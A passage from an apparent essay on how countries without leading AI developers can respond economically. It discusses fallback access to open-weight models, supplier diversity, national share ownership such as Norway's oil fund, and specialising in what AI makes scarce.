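Leicht argues strongly against trying to become self-sufficient. A government might begin by requiring its offices to buy a national model. If that model is worse than foreign ones, companies that have to use it will struggle against foreign competitors and ask for protection too. As protection spreads, removing it becomes more painful. Taiwan and South Korea protected their industries and later opened up successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world. Ageing European countries would fall further behind while protected, and the leading countries would have no reason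 to buy from their second-best AI industries.

A country can prepare to lose access to foreign AI without blocking it. Suppose American models are worth $100 billion a year to Germany and open-weight models would be worth $80 billion. Without a fallback, Germany might give up almost $100 billion a year in payments and political concessions to keep its access. If it had the chips and staff to run open models, it would have no reason to give up more than the $20 billion difference. So the fallback could be worth its cost even if Germany rarely used it.

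The World Bank similarly recommends that developing countries buy from suppliers in several countries rather than build everything themselves, and make sure they can replace one supplier without rebuilding the whole system. It cites India's UPI and Brazil's Pix, payment networks that many banks and apps can join.

This reply answers Leicht's broader suggestion that countries must accept deep dependence, but not his case against protection. The fallback would be weakest in contests such as cybersecurity, where the side with the best model has an advantage.

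### Owning shares and supplying what is scarce

A country can also own part of the AI industry without having a developer. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, asked what countries like India and Nigeria should do. Imas said that economists had given the question too little attention. Trammell wanted such countries to start buying into the AI economy now, either through a national fund or by subsidising citizens' own investments. He thought this was urgent because their people own so little of the world economy.

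Trammell would put this ahead of retraining because AI might arrive quickly, but he would do both in case it doesn't. Patel doubted that countries with poor schools could become unusually good at retraining people. Imas replied that poor countries sometimes skip a stage of development, and gave the example of mobile banking, which he said is much more common in Nigeria than in Germany.

Buying shares is the only one of these options that still works if human labour loses its value everywhere. Norway has no leading developer, but its oil fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. Nigeria would find it very hard to do the same, because giving each of its roughly 240 million people $1,000 in shares would cost $240 billion, most of what the country produces in a year. The poorest countries are already heavily in debt, and borrowing to buy shares could ruin them if prices fell.

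Foreign governments would also have to respect the owners' rights. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine. Even a country at peace with the West, such as Nigeria, would have to avoid serious quarrels with the countries where it had invested if it relied on foreign shares for most of its income.

Leicht also suggests specialising in whatever AI makes scarce. The Netherlands has ASML's chip-printing machines, South Korea makes memory chips, and Taiwan makes processors. Germany, Italy and Japan have manufacturing skills that AI developers will need to turn designs for robots, drones and medicines into products. Other countries could concentrate on health care, crafts and tourism, which Korinek and Stiglitz also consider relatively resistant to automation. They add that AI could help farmers in poor countries decide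 what to plant and get fair prices for their crops.

Germany is well placed to do this for some years, and Nigeria much less so. But German engineers' skills would stop being scarce once robots could build and repair other robots. The factories' owners might keep earning money, but their employees would not. Leicht accepts that no such position is permanent and says the income gives a country time to find the next one. Under full automation, there may be no next one for workers, so a government would do better to tax the income while it lasts and invest the money in shares owned by its citizens.
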